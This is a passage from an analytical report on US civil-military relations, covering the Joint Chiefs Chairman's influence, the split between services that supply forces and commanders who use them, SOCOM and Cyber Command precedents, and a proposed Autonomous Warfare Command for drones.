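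The outlet to Congress matters most if the President is misusing a force, because it is the only one of the three that leads outside the executive branch. A chief who uses it must tell the Secretary first but does not need permission.

### How a man without troops gains weight

*Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), Section 163 in the U.S. Code, lets the President route orders to the combatant commanders, and reports from them, through the Chairman. It also lets the Secretary assign the Chairman to oversee the commands, but states that this gives him no command authority. The Chairman therefore sees most orders before the commanders do and most of their reports before the Secretary does.

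The Chairman is also the commanders' spokesman, and he combines their requests into recommendations to the Secretary. A commander who wants more missile defenses has reason to stay on good terms with him, because he will rank that request against ten others.

Congress enlarged this role in the defense act for fiscal 2017, under the heading of "global military integration". Under Section 153 (U.S. Code, *Chairman*), he now advises the President and the Secretary on ongoing operations, and advises the Secretary on moving forces between combatant commands when a threat crosses their boundaries. For example, Central Command might want an aircraft carrier for a crisis with Iran while Indo-Pacific Command wants to keep it near Taiwan. Each commander would argue for his own region. The Chairman is the senior officer whose job covers both, so a Secretary with an hour to decide would probably start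 from his recommendation.

The arrangement has merit, since somebody has to compare the regions and the Secretary cannot do all the work himself. Wills, a critic of the act, thinks rivalry with great powers calls for more central direction than regional commanders provide. But the Chairman can influence where a force goes without bearing a commander's responsibility for what it does there.

*All Rise for Chairman Powell*, a National Interest essay from the time of the 1991 Gulf War, described an early example. It said the Joint Staff's operations directorate, working with the Chairman and the regional commander, played the main part in drafting the order of battle for Desert Storm. The essay warned that the new structure rested on "the good judgement of one uniformed man".

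### Colin Powell and the single voice

General Colin Powell, Chairman from 1989 to 1993, was the first to serve his whole term under the act. Two historians made him the center of a dispute about civilian control. Richard Kohn wrote in *Out of control* (1994) that the military was more alienated from its civilian leaders than at any time in American history. In *The Soldier, the Statesman, and the Military Historian*, Weigley (1999) repeated his 1993 charge that Powell had gone beyond a soldier's customary role to pre-empt civilian decisions on prolonging the Gulf War and on intervening in Bosnia.

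Neither was predicting a coup. Kohn thought the chance of a military takeover "virtually nil", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap*. He feared that elected officials would stay in office but lose control of policy. A popular general can weaken their control without disobeying anyone. If he is known to oppose a limited air campaign, the President must publicly overrule him to order one, and may decide not to.

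But much of Kohn's evidence has little to do with the 1986 act. He cites a two-star general who had to retire after disparaging President Bill Clinton, and officers at an Army college who jeered a congressman. He traces the trouble to the huge standing military of the early Cold War and notes that Clinton had little experience of military affairs. Nielsen reviewed the debate and found similarly mixed explanations. Some writers blamed the Chairman's new authority, while others blamed the combination of a weak President and a strong general. They never agreed on how serious the problem was.

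Powell answered Kohn in The National Interest's *An Exchange on Civil-Military Relations*. He wrote that two Presidents and two Secretaries had "exercised solid, unmistakable civilian control over the Armed Forces and especially me", and that he had always acted with their prior knowledge. He added that Dick Cheney had shown he knew how to fire generals and that Les Aspin, Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, had rejected his recommendations.

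In defending the act, Locher argues that clear advice from an officer independent of the services strengthens the Secretary, who can use that officer as an ally against them. Before 1986, the services united against the Secretary on issues they cared about. By 2001, Locher wrote, most disputes set the Secretary and the Chairman against the services, rather than civilians against soldiers. Cheney called the advice he received a significant improvement.

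But Locher also conceded part of the critics' case. The Joint Staff had become much more capable than the Secretary's own civilian staff, partly because the civilian staff had got worse. This weakened the civilian voice and was one reason for his B-minus.

### The test of Bosnia

Bosnia is a useful test because Weigley named it and the advice and decisions are well documented. Serb forces were besieging Sarajevo in 1992, and many Americans wanted air strikes to stop the shelling. Powell argued against limited strikes without a clear political aim, first in an interview with The New York Times that September and then in an article for the paper in October, a few weeks before a presidential election. President George H. W. Bush did not want to intervene either, so Powell was not defying an order. But Clinton had called for tougher action during the campaign, and Powell, the most trusted soldier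 in the country, had told the public why it might fail.

This partly supports Kohn and Weigley. A Chairman before the act could also have written to a newspaper, but only as one member of a committee, whereas Powell wrote as the principal military adviser. The National Interest's *Tradition Abandoned* later listed this habit of ruling out options in advance as a sign of a crisis in civil-military relations.

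The decisions of 1993 fit the charge less well. In April the Air Force chief, General Merrill McPeak, told a Senate subcommittee that American aircraft could attack Serb artillery at little risk to themselves, so making the Chairman the principal military adviser had not silenced the other chiefs. In May, despite Powell's doubts, Clinton chose to combine air strikes with lifting the arms embargo on the Bosnian government, and he sent Secretary of State Warren Christopher to Europe to win support. Britain and France, whose peacekeepers on the ground would have been exposed to retaliation, refused. By then Clinton had doubts of his own, and he let the plan drop.

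NATO finally bombed the Bosnian Serbs in August and September 1995, when General John Shalikashvili was Chairman and had the same legal powers Powell had held. The policy had changed while the law had not, which suggests that Powell's fame and Clinton's inexperience mattered more than section 151. The comparison is imperfect, because the massacre at Srebrenica that July had also changed the politics. The act made Powell's opinion easier to hear and harder to dilute, but it did not give him the decision, and Locher's argument is the stronger one on that point. His claim that clear advice strengthens civilians holds only if they can check that advice, through their own staff or another chief.

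Powell was much gentler with the services. The act required the Chairman to review their roles and missions every three years, and Senator Sam Nunn urged him to make the review "no-holds-barred", complaining that the country was paying for four air forces. Powell's report did not impress Nunn, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*. Handy (2005), in *Civilian Control, Good Advice and Service Management*, found that the act's effect on relations between civilians and the military depended heavily on whether the issue was personnel, operations or money. The Chairman's influence in a debate over air strikes is therefore a poor guide to his influence over what the Air Force buys.

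Kohn and Weigley worried about generals who were too strong for a President. But a President might also misuse the armed forces. A Chairman whom the public trusts, and who makes his objections known, makes it politically riskier for the President to give a reckless order. If the Chairman is weak or compliant, the only official military opinion the President gets is the one he wants.

### When software does the staff work

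Automated forces could increase the Joint Staff's influence over operations or let others bypass it. Much depends on who runs the software that plans operations and divides up the machines.

First, a program that ranks requests for forces could make the Joint Staff stronger. Suppose that Indo-Pacific Command and Central Command each want the same 200 drones. The program estimates how much each request would improve the chance of success, multiplies that by a weight for the mission's importance, and ranks the results. The Pacific request has an estimated benefit of 0.5 and a weight of 1.0, so it scores 0.50. The Central Command request has an estimated benefit of 0.7. With a weight of 0.6 it scores 0.42 and loses, but with a weight of 0.8 it scores 0.56 and wins. If the Joint Staff chose the weight, it has largely decided who gets the drones before the Secretary sees the list. He can still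 overrule the ranking, but he would need to know that the result depended on using 0.6 rather than 0.8.

The law already gives the Chairman duties close to such choices. He advises the Secretary on the transfer of forces, data standards, and how command systems connect. In 2017 Congress also directed him to set up an organization in the Joint Staff that recommends how to divide surveillance and reconnaissance resources among the commands. Regional commanders must supply data on how well these resources worked, in a form that allows "standardized, objective evaluation". Under the statute, people make the recommendations and the Secretary decides. Having a program make the recommendations instead would require little change to the procedure.

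The case for a bypass starts with planning software meant for regional commands. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a system of AI tools for drafting and testing military plans. Its first intended users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. A regional headquarters that can produce and compare its own plans in hours needs the Joint Staff's planners less.

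Civilians could gain from this too. Moltke could refuse the Kaiser because nobody else in Germany could write another timetable before the trains had to leave. A Secretary whose own analysts can run the planning software could ask for an alternative plan and get it the same day. He would then depend less on the Chairman's account of what is possible, provided that his analysts understood the program's assumptions.

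This report cites no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which software determined which command got a drone force, or in which a Chairman lost influence as a result. Thunderforge shows where the Pentagon wanted planning tools, but not who prevailed in a decision. The report infers both outcomes from the law and from how staffs work.

Bypassing the Chairman would matter more for the misuse of force. Section 163 says that the President "may" route communications through the Chairman, so the President may also leave the Chairman out. This would be difficult with a crewed force, because moving ships, tankers and munitions across several commands takes so much staff work that the Joint Staff would soon notice. Using drones already in the region, with a plan written by the commander's own software, takes much less staff work. The Chairman could then learn of a strike only after the launch, too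 late to give advice or for the other chiefs to dissent from it.

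## Why the services supply forces but do not command them

The 1986 act made the armed services force providers and the combatant commanders force employers. A commander can write his own plan, but he usually has to get the drones and the people to launch them from a service. How much this restrains him depends on what he has to go back to the service for and how soon he runs out of it.

### What a service controls

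Under the U.S. Code, the functions of the Secretary of the Army include recruiting, organizing, supplying, equipping, training and mobilizing. Equipping covers research and development, so the Army decides years ahead what kinds of drone a commander can ask for. These functions are subject to the chapter of Title 10 on combatant commands, so a service secretary can't use power over training or supply to countermand an operation.

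The services also control officers' careers. A board drawn mostly from the candidate's own service recommends which captains become majors and which colonels become generals. The board reads an officer's evaluations from a combatant command, but a posting there usually lasts two or three years of a career that may last twenty or thirty.

Before a unit deploys, its service certifies that it is ready. A Navy carrier group, for example, has to pass a final exercise at sea lasting several weeks. Weapons and aircraft need separate safety approvals. After deployment, the service keeps administrative control, which covers pay, personnel records, equipment maintenance and much routine discipline.

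### How a force reaches a commander

The department distributes forces through global force management. Donnelly, a Marine colonel who ran this work at a combatant command, divides it into five connected processes. The Secretary of Defense first tells the services how many units of each kind to keep ready, and at what level. He then assigns some units to combatant commands for continuing use and allocates others for a limited time under an annual plan. The Chairman tells war planners which capabilities they can reasonably expect to have, and later assesses whether the distribution worked.

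A commander who needs more midyear submits a request for forces. Suppose Southern Command wants 200 more attack drones in March. Its staff describes the mission and the risk of going without them. The Joint Staff checks the request, the services report what they could send, and any commander who would lose drones can object. If the Secretary agrees, he signs an order that changes the annual plan.

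According to War on the Rocks, the Secretary signs such an order whenever forces move from one combatant command to another, which can happen many times a day. The article calls for more rigorous analysis of these decisions and supports a pending bipartisan bill that would require congressional oversight of them. A Secretary who signs several orders a day can't examine each one closely, so much of the scrutiny must come from the staffs below him.

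Some officers would prefer that commanders request forces less often. Reed (2016), in *Advantages of Assigned Forces*, argued for assigning more units to combatant commands. A commander can train for years with a unit he keeps, and he knows what it can do. He also has to explain less often to anyone outside his headquarters why he wants it.

### Whether the split restrains a commander

The best argument that separating supply from command guards against a disloyal commander is that another institution chooses and trains his officers and troops, and will promote them after they leave him. A combatant commander can't recruit a force for its loyalty to him, and he can't offer most of its members a career. The late Roman Republic shows the danger of the opposite arrangement. Soldiers there looked to their general for plunder and land, and in 88 BC Sulla's troops followed him against Rome.

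The second argument is that asking for forces exposes a plan to people who may doubt it. In 1999 General Wesley Clark, the head of European Command, asked for Army Apache attack helicopters for the air war over Kosovo. Army leaders and other service chiefs worried about Serbian air defenses and using the helicopters without a ground force. President Bill Clinton sent 24 Apaches to Albania, with several thousand soldiers to support and protect them, but never approved their use in combat.

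The Army sent the helicopters and didn't veto the operation. Its doubts mattered because Clinton and his advisers came to share them. Because Clark had to request the Apaches, the Army could raise those doubts before the aircraft were in place. It would not have had that chance if he had already kept a squadron of them in Albania.

A service can also limit a commander without meaning to. In 2008 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted many more Predator drones for surveillance. The Air Force insisted that trained pilots fly them, and its schools couldn't produce pilots fast enough. Defense Secretary Robert Gates publicly complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war had been "like pulling teeth", and he set up a task force to speed up deliveries. The Air Force didn't object to the missions, but its training system limited how many could be flown. A drone that flies itself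 removes most of that limit.

The split between supply and command is arguably not a check, because by law the Secretary of Defense decides which command has which forces. A service chief who dislikes an operation therefore can't recall his units from it. He could try to slow the delivery of spare parts or replacements, but the Secretary could order him to stop, and the President could replace him.

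His leverage also takes time to work. A unit that arrives with trained people, full magazines and working equipment can fight for days or weeks before it needs anything from home. That may be enough time for a commander to start a war, or for a President to use troops unlawfully in an American city. Withholding supplies restrains a long campaign better than a single night's operation, as was true of crewed forces.

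The services have little power over a decision to use force once a unit has arrived. They have much more influence over who is in the unit and what those people have learned to regard as lawful and normal. Because that influence works through people, it shrinks when the unit needs fewer of them.

### What a fighter squadron and a drone unit need

A squadron of 24 F-16 fighters and the stock of 300 one-way attack drones from the earlier example can both hit a radar site, but they rely on a service in very different ways.

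| Input | F-16 squadron | One-way attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Pilots with about two years of training or more | Operators with a much shorter course |
| Practice | Regular flying to keep skills current | Mostly simulation, with occasional launches |
| Upkeep | Daily work by specialists and periodic overhauls | Storage, inspection and replacement of failures |
| Launch site | Runway, fuel and hangars | A truck, a ground launcher or a ship's deck |
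| Munitions | Bombs and missiles from service stocks | New drones, since each flies once |
| Data links | Radios, satellites and encryption keys | The same if operators redirect drones in flight |
| Software | Updates tested for each type of aircraft | Updates that can go to the whole stock |

The research organization RAND estimated in 2019 that training one F-16 pilot to a basic level cost about $5.6 million. LUCAS, the one-way attack drone that Central Command deployed in 2025, costs roughly $35,000, so the same money would buy about 160 drones. A commander can get that pilot only from the Air Force, but any Pentagon office with the money and a contract can buy the drones.

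Such an office could also keep them in a warehouse for years, load new software before shipping them and send a small team to launch them. The service would then do much less to train operators, keep them in practice and manage their careers. It would also no longer watch a unit work up to readiness over many months, which is when its officers learn what the unit is for.

Large drones don't fit this description well. A Reaper, which flies for many hours and comes back, needs pilots, sensor operators, mechanics and a runway, so its unit depends on the Air Force about as much as a fighter squadron does. Cheap machines, simple upkeep and software that does the flying together weaken the service's position.

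Even with the cheapest drones, a commander would still depend on others for supplies. If he launched 300 a night, a stock of 3,000 would last ten nights, and then he would need more from the factory. He would also need warheads, and the Army manages most conventional ammunition for all the services. Spare parts matter less for a weapon that flies once, but launchers and control stations still need repairs.

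Data links can give an organization outside the chain of command a faster way to interfere with an operation. Drones that report back or take new targets in flight may rely on satellites that the Space Force operates and on encryption keys that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplies. Cutting off either could stop an operation within minutes. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates using a stored map needs no link after launch, and militaries want more drones that can operate without links because enemies jam signals.

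Whoever approves software releases for a drone fleet could have more power over it than any service chief had over a fighter wing. They can change how thousands of drones behave, or refuse to fix a fault that grounds them. The commander still depends on an outsider if a service or a separate testing office approves the releases, but not if his own headquarters does. Central purchasing therefore moves part of the provider's leverage to whoever controls the releases, so the law has to specify who that is.

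### Special Operations Command gets its own money

Congress has twice given a combatant command many of a service's powers. It first did so for Special Operations Command (SOCOM) in 1986, six weeks after Reagan signed the act, because the services had a poor record as providers. Olson (2021), in *USSOCOM and SOF*, recalls that special operations units struggled for money and credibility in the 1970s under conventional commanders who didn't much want them. Eric Olson, a retired admiral who led SOCOM from 2007 to 2011, is hardly neutral, but the failure at Desert One had already shown how little the services had jointly invested in such missions.

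Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen sponsored an amendment that created the command, a civilian assistant secretary post to oversee it, and a separate line in the defense budget. The Pentagon objected strongly. According to Olson, the Chairman opposed the plan because it would keep the Joint Chiefs and the services out of the budget for special operations. The Army, Navy, and Air Force were slow to hand over their units, and the Marine Corps did not create a component for the command until 2006.

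The amendment became section 167 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for special operations forces*. Under that section, SOCOM's commander develops doctrine, trains forces, sets priorities for equipment, prepares a budget and controls how the money is spent. Congress added the power to sign contracts in 1987, along with an inspector general to audit them. In 1988 it rewrote the list of the commander's powers to include budget proposals and control over spending.

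He may buy only what the law calls "special operations-peculiar" equipment and supplies. For example, the Army can buy a standard Black Hawk helicopter, and SOCOM then pays for the extra radar and refueling gear its crews need. In the mid-2020s the command had about 70,000 people and a budget of nearly $14 billion a year. Olson wrote in 2021 that it had never received more than three percent of the department's funds, and that it didn't buy fighters, bombers, ships or submarines.

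The services also kept control of careers. SOCOM's commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the military departments on assignments and special pay, but the departments decide. Olson complained that this made it hard to keep, for example, an expert on one small region without hurting that person's chances of promotion. He still opposed turning SOCOM into a service, because its chief would have more administrative work and a more complicated chain of command.

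SOCOM also does not command most of its own forces in action. Unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise, section 167 puts a special operations mission under the combatant commander for the region where it takes place. For example, SOCOM prepares a team of Navy SEALs for Africa, and the head of Africa Command commands it there. The President or the Secretary can put SOCOM's commander in charge of a particular mission. Olson says this happens occasionally when a mission is especially sensitive, urgent or precise.

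Nunn-Cohen therefore combined the roles of supplying and commanding forces less than its reputation suggests. It moved much of the work of supplying special operations forces from the services to a joint command, but by default it left their use to a separate regional commander, who still has to accept responsibility for what the SEALs do.

The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low Intensity Conflict is SOCOM's civilian overseer. In 2016 Congress put this official between the Secretary of Defense and SOCOM's commander for administration, budget and equipment, much as a service secretary stands above a service chief. The assistant secretary is not in the chain of command for operations.

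The office has been weaker in practice than in law. Olson counted eight people in the post between 2014 and 2021, only two of them confirmed by the Senate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in 2019 that the department had not set clear deadlines for finishing the 2016 changes and lacked an adequate plan for staffing the office. A four-star commander with a large headquarters will usually know more than a temporary civilian with a few aides.

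### Cyber Command goes further

Congress copied much of this model for Cyber Command, which operates on and defends military computer networks. Section 167b of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2016), became law in December 2016. It described the command's principal function as preparing cyber forces to carry out missions, so Cyber Command was to be mainly a provider of forces, like SOCOM.

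That lasted about four years. In December 2017 Congress deleted the subsection on who commands a cyber mission, which, like SOCOM's, had left command to the regional commander by default. In January 2021 it also replaced the statement of Cyber Command's purpose. Under the current version, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* in the U.S. Code, that purpose is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" military cyber planning and operations. Cyber Command now builds much of its force and runs operations with it, under the ordinary chain of command from the President and the Secretary.

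A practical reason for the change was that an attacker in one country may use servers in a second to break into a network in a third, and no regional commander is responsible for all three. Cyber Command also has a broad mission, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes as defending the department's systems, supporting other commanders and defending the country from cyberattacks.

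Cyber Command gained control over its money in steps. A 2015 law let it buy up to $75 million of cyber equipment and services a year. A December 2021 law gave its commander control over spending to train, equip, operate and sustain the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out most of the command's operations. From fiscal 2024 the commander also controlled the planning of that budget, which shifted control of roughly $2 billion a year from the military services to the command. The military services still pay the troops and support the buildings they use.

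Congress went further on software in 2022, when it ordered the military departments to transfer the main programs for cyber weapons, sensors and data systems to an office inside Cyber Command within five years. The commander became the only official who sets requirements for those programs. Cyber Command will thus direct attacks, decide what the attack software should do, and manage its purchase.

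Cyber Command's civilian overseer, the Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of Defense, has authority over its administration, readiness, organization and specialized equipment, but section 167b expressly excludes operations. Since the command began in 2010, every commander has also headed the NSA, the country's main electronic spying agency. This gives the commander unusually good intelligence and concentrates still more power in one office.

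Cyber Command still depends on the services for one thing, its people. The services recruit and train most of the roughly 6,000 people in the Cyber Mission Force, which had 133 teams by 2018, with more planned since. GAO reported in 2019 that many teams that had once met the standard for full capability no longer had all the trained people they needed. In 2022 Congress ordered a plan to correct the shortfalls, naming three kinds of specialist: those who gain access to networks, those who write the tools and those who analyze how to exploit a target.

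*United States Cyber Force*, a 2024 study by Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery, blamed the services for the shortages. The study, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew on more than 75 interviews with current and former officers and recommended a separate cyber service. In 2025 the Pentagon chose instead to give Cyber Command more influence over recruiting, training and careers. The shortages are good evidence that the services that provide forces can limit the command that employs them for years, even if the command controls its own budget. But they limited operations against legitimate and illegitimate targets alike, because the services were not judging the command's operations.

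### What auditors found, and what they didn't look for

The auditors' main complaint about SOCOM has been that the total spending on special operations forces is hard to determine. GAO reported in 2015 that authorized military positions in special operations had grown from about 42,800 in 2001 to 62,800 in 2014, while the command's own funding had roughly tripled after inflation. Congress could see that funding, but the services also paid for special operations forces and did not report their share consistently, so nobody could give a reliable total. Dividing the work between SOCOM and the services had kept a second institution involved and made special operations harder to oversee.

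SOCOM's review of its own culture, published in January 2020, is more relevant to the combination of roles. General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, ordered the review after a series of misconduct cases. The reviewers found no systemic ethics problem, but they did find that the emphasis on deploying forces and completing missions had sometimes damaged leadership, discipline and accountability. Junior leaders went on deployments when they should have been at home developing their teams.

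This is what one would expect if a command that wants to use a force also has to look after it, because the next mission is always more urgent than next year's training. But nearly two decades of war also explain it, and regional commanders had asked for most of the deployments. The review came from inside the command, which may have softened its treatment of misconduct but gives some weight to its criticism of the pace of operations.

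GAO studied the two commands' money, staffing, readiness and organization. It did not test whether a commander who trains and equips his own force finds it easier to carry out an improper order. SOCOM has existed since the late 1980s and Cyber Command since 2010, and neither has attempted to seize power, which is some reassurance. But both remained small and relied on the services for people, and SOCOM also relied on them for ships, large aircraft and ammunition. Their record therefore can't show what would happen if a command did not need most of that support.

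Congress has also taken such powers back. In 2003 it gave buying authority to Joint Forces Command, which tested new ways of fighting and supplied forces to other commands. President Barack Obama approved the command's closure in January 2011, and Congress repealed the authority in 2018, as the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands* records. But by then the command had no forces of its own. If Congress withdrew the same powers from a command with thousands of stored drones, the command would keep the drones until the Secretary ordered them transferred.

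Cyber Command is the closer precedent for the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would also have service-like authorities. Both depend heavily on software that one headquarters can buy and update for the whole force. But Cyber Command has to wait for the services to send it skilled people, and a shortage can hold back its operations. The new command would have much less need to wait for people, because software would fly its drones.

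## The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

AutoWarCom grew out of the Pentagon's slow delivery of autonomous systems. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later the department had delivered only hundreds. The work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Southern Command later turned to for equipment. The Pentagon put the Group inside Special Operations Command because that command could move quickly and had flexible buying powers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

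### From a subordinate command to a four-star one

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Group for fiscal 2027, up from about $226 million previously. The request is about four times Special Operations Command's annual budget. The total request for drones and defenses against them, including the Group's funding, was nearly $74 billion.

On April 29, 2026, a few days after Southern Command announced its own drone command, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the department would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. A sub-unified command is a permanent joint headquarters within a combatant command, from which it takes its authority. Examples include U.S. Forces Korea, which reports to Indo-Pacific Command, and Joint Special Operations Command, which DefenseScoop cited and which belongs to Special Operations Command. Under this plan, the head of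 the drone force would have reported to a combatant commander rather than directly to the Secretary.

On June 11, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the President create a full combatant command under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Section 917 of the committee's annual defense policy bill calls it the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM).

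On June 29 Hegseth put most of the department's drone buying under one office, headed by the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (the "portfolio manager"). The portfolio manager also took over direction of the Group's missions and money, but the Group's staff stayed where they were.

Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on September 30 as a combatant command with "service-like authorities", so its commander would report directly to the Secretary. According to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), he told the portfolio manager's office to prepare the command through Project Agincourt. He appointed Owen West and Max Strasiser to run it. West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, had led the Defense Innovation Unit. Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, had developed unmanned boats and aircraft for special operations.

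West and Strasiser set their deadlines in a one-page memo on November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to send guidance to the force by December 4, confer with Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and give Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander by January 7. AutoWarCom is to reach initial operational capability, when it can start part of its work, by October 1, 2027.

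At the start of December 2026, AutoWarCom had an approved mission and a timetable, but no permanent commander, no statute of its own and no assured funding.

### What section 917 would allow

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) leaves the decision to the President, who "may" establish RASCOM under section 161 of Title 10, the provision Trump used for Space Command in 2018. For six existing regional commands, the same bill uses "shall". If the President did create RASCOM, its commander would have the usual command functions of section 164 and these further powers:

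- **Force generation.** The commander would oversee the preparation of robotic units. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each set up a component command to organize, train and equip them, with its own career paths and promotion tracks.
- **Training.** A joint headquarters under RASCOM would plan and run exercises for units from several services.
- **Doctrine.** The commander would develop the general principles for fighting with robotic systems, and the joint headquarters would develop the detailed tactics.
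- **Requirements and standards.** The same headquarters would decide what new systems must be able to do and how they connect with one another.
- **Testing.** The commander would be the department's main judge of whether a robotic system works in realistic conditions. He could set up test ranges, write test plans and issue reports.
- **Limited buying.** The Secretary could let the commander sign contracts for equipment and software.
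- **A separate budget category.** Congress would see RASCOM's money on its own, as it does for Special Operations Command.
- **Employment "through other combatant commands".** RASCOM would set up a subordinate command for each region and pay for it, but the regional commander would have operational control.

RASCOM's buying power is wider than "limited" suggests. A contract for experiments, prototypes or first deliveries may not exceed $20 million. That would buy around 570 one-way attack drones at about $35,000 each, nearly enough for two of the 300-drone strikes described earlier. The cap does not apply to purchases from catalogs of products for which a service has already agreed on prices and terms with the seller, so once the Army lists a drone, RASCOM could buy as many as its budget allows. The services keep some control because they decide what goes into the catalogs.

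The testing power also has an exception. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official whom Congress made independent of the services, would keep his role for programs on his oversight list. That list usually includes expensive programs but may leave out a cheap drone that the command buys in small batches. If it does, the officer who wants the drone would also decide whether it works.

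RASCOM's commander could command forces in another commander's area only if that commander handed over operational control or the Secretary specifically directed it. The bill also excludes space systems, autonomous cyber weapons, nuclear command networks and the sensors for missile defense and attack warning from the RASCOM commander's authority. But section 917 does not give the commander a civilian overseer like the assistant secretary for special operations or the Principal Cyber Advisor. Congress would get an annual report on the command.

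### Who would hold each power

Hegseth's description of AutoWarCom is much less specific than the Senate text. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which relays reporting by The Intercept, says he promised it manpower, a budget and "acquisition authorities". West and Strasiser gave themselves until the end of December to discuss the details with Congress, so the last column below is partly inference. "Configure" means choosing the software, settings and updates that decide how a machine behaves.

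| Power | Normal split | Special Operations Command | Senate text (RASCOM) | Pentagon plan (AutoWarCom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Services | The command for special equipment, services for the rest | The command within limits and from service catalogs, services for the rest | The command, with a wider role than in the Senate text; the portfolio manager directs most buying now |
| Test | Service test agencies, with an independent Director for listed programs | Mostly the command for special equipment | The command, except for listed programs | The portfolio manager now, probably the command later |
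| Train | Services, with joint training by combatant commanders | The command, after basic training by the services | The command, through service components | Shared with service components |
| Set doctrine | Services, and the Chairman for joint doctrine | The command, for special operations | The command | Probably the command |
| Configure | Service program offices | The command for special equipment | The command sets requirements and standards; the text does not name who approves software updates | The portfolio manager now, probably the command later |
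| Employ | Usually the regional commander | The regional commander, unless the President or Secretary directs otherwise | The regional commander, unless he hands over control or the Secretary directs otherwise | Unsettled |

The bottom row matters most for the separation of supply from command. The Pentagon's approved mission for AutoWarCom is to lead the department in autonomous warfare, to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities and to "deliver persistent combat power". Building and sustaining are a provider's work, but delivering combat power could mean either handing ready units to a regional commander or ordering them to attack.

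### What the Secretary could do without a new law

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Section 113 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exercise his powers through any person or organization in the department unless a law forbids it. The available authorities don't include powers that Congress gave to another official or kept for itself.

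Hegseth's June memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), shows how far delegation can go. (The executive branch has also called the Department of Defense the Department of War since 2025.) The memo mainly covers buying small and medium drones, unmanned boats, ground robots and the software that runs swarms, but it excludes existing major programs. The portfolio manager decides when a program may move to its next stage. The secretaries of the military departments must buy drones as the manager directs, as far as the law allows.

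Hegseth's seven-page document, issued without a vote, also authorizes the manager to set technical and safety standards, oversee operational tests and decide when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can order changes to the services' drone budgets in coordination with the service secretaries, and the Deputy Secretary settles disputes. A service must coordinate with the manager before discussing one of these programs with Congress.

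He set one limit on the manager's power. The manager can take control of people and organizations elsewhere in the department, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so in June the official who bought drones could not also command them.

Existing law would let Trump and Hegseth make one officer both provider and employer of a large part of the drone force without Congress voting to combine the two jobs. Section 161 already lets the President establish a combatant command and notify Congress afterwards, although Vincent writes that a new one requires statutory authorization. Hegseth could then assign forces to the command under section 162, and its commander would automatically have the power to employ them under section 164. Hegseth could also give the commander much of the portfolio manager's authority over buying, standards and testing.

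Delegating authority does not provide funding. The Senate bill would let the Secretary transfer up to $6 billion between accounts in fiscal 2027, but that limit covers the whole department and is about a ninth of the Group's request. He could not use such a transfer for anything Congress had refused to authorize.

The Secretary of Defense also can't simply take over recruiting and promotion from the services. Laws assign those functions to the military departments, and section 125 of Title 10 bars him from substantially transferring a function that a law assigns to someone else, unless the President finds the transfer necessary because of hostilities or an imminent threat of them. The Secretary can't exempt a program from testing that a statute requires, and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander.

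A command created by delegation would be easier to abolish than one created by statute, because the next Secretary could undo it with another memo. But it would not be subject to the conditions in section 917, including the $20 million cap, the rule that regional commanders normally control operations, and the annual report. If Congress does nothing, AutoWarCom could therefore start with fewer limits, though also with less money.

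The Pentagon may need new powers less urgently than it suggests. According to War on the Rocks, lawmakers worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible authorities Congress gave it in recent years. Replicator's slow start is therefore weak evidence for a new command, unless the cause was a lack of legal authority.

### The case for one command

The main argument for a drone command is that the services buy and train separately. Each has its own drones, control stations and software, and each decides how much to spend on them instead of on ships, tanks or fighters. A shared command could set one standard for the data links, buy in bulk and send a software fix to every unit at once. The obvious precedent for the problem of separate equipment is Grenada, where the services' radios were incompatible.

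Senate committee officials also pointed to Replicator's difficulties in generating and delivering forces, according to *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A program can buy a thousand drones without providing the trained crews, spare parts or plan that a commander needs to use them. RASCOM would combine those jobs. The officials preferred a combatant command to a new service, which would need its own department-wide system for recruiting, promotion and support.

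The foreign model is Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which Ukraine created in 2024 as a separate branch alongside the army, navy and air force. Novelly reports that Senate committee staff cited it. Vincent quotes Hegseth as saying at Quantico that no one type of drone wins wars and that Ukraine shows the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". Ukrainian drone operators and manufacturers exchange information constantly, because a radio frequency that works one month may be jammed the next. An American unit that has to send its complaint through a service, a program office and a contractor will usually adapt more slowly.

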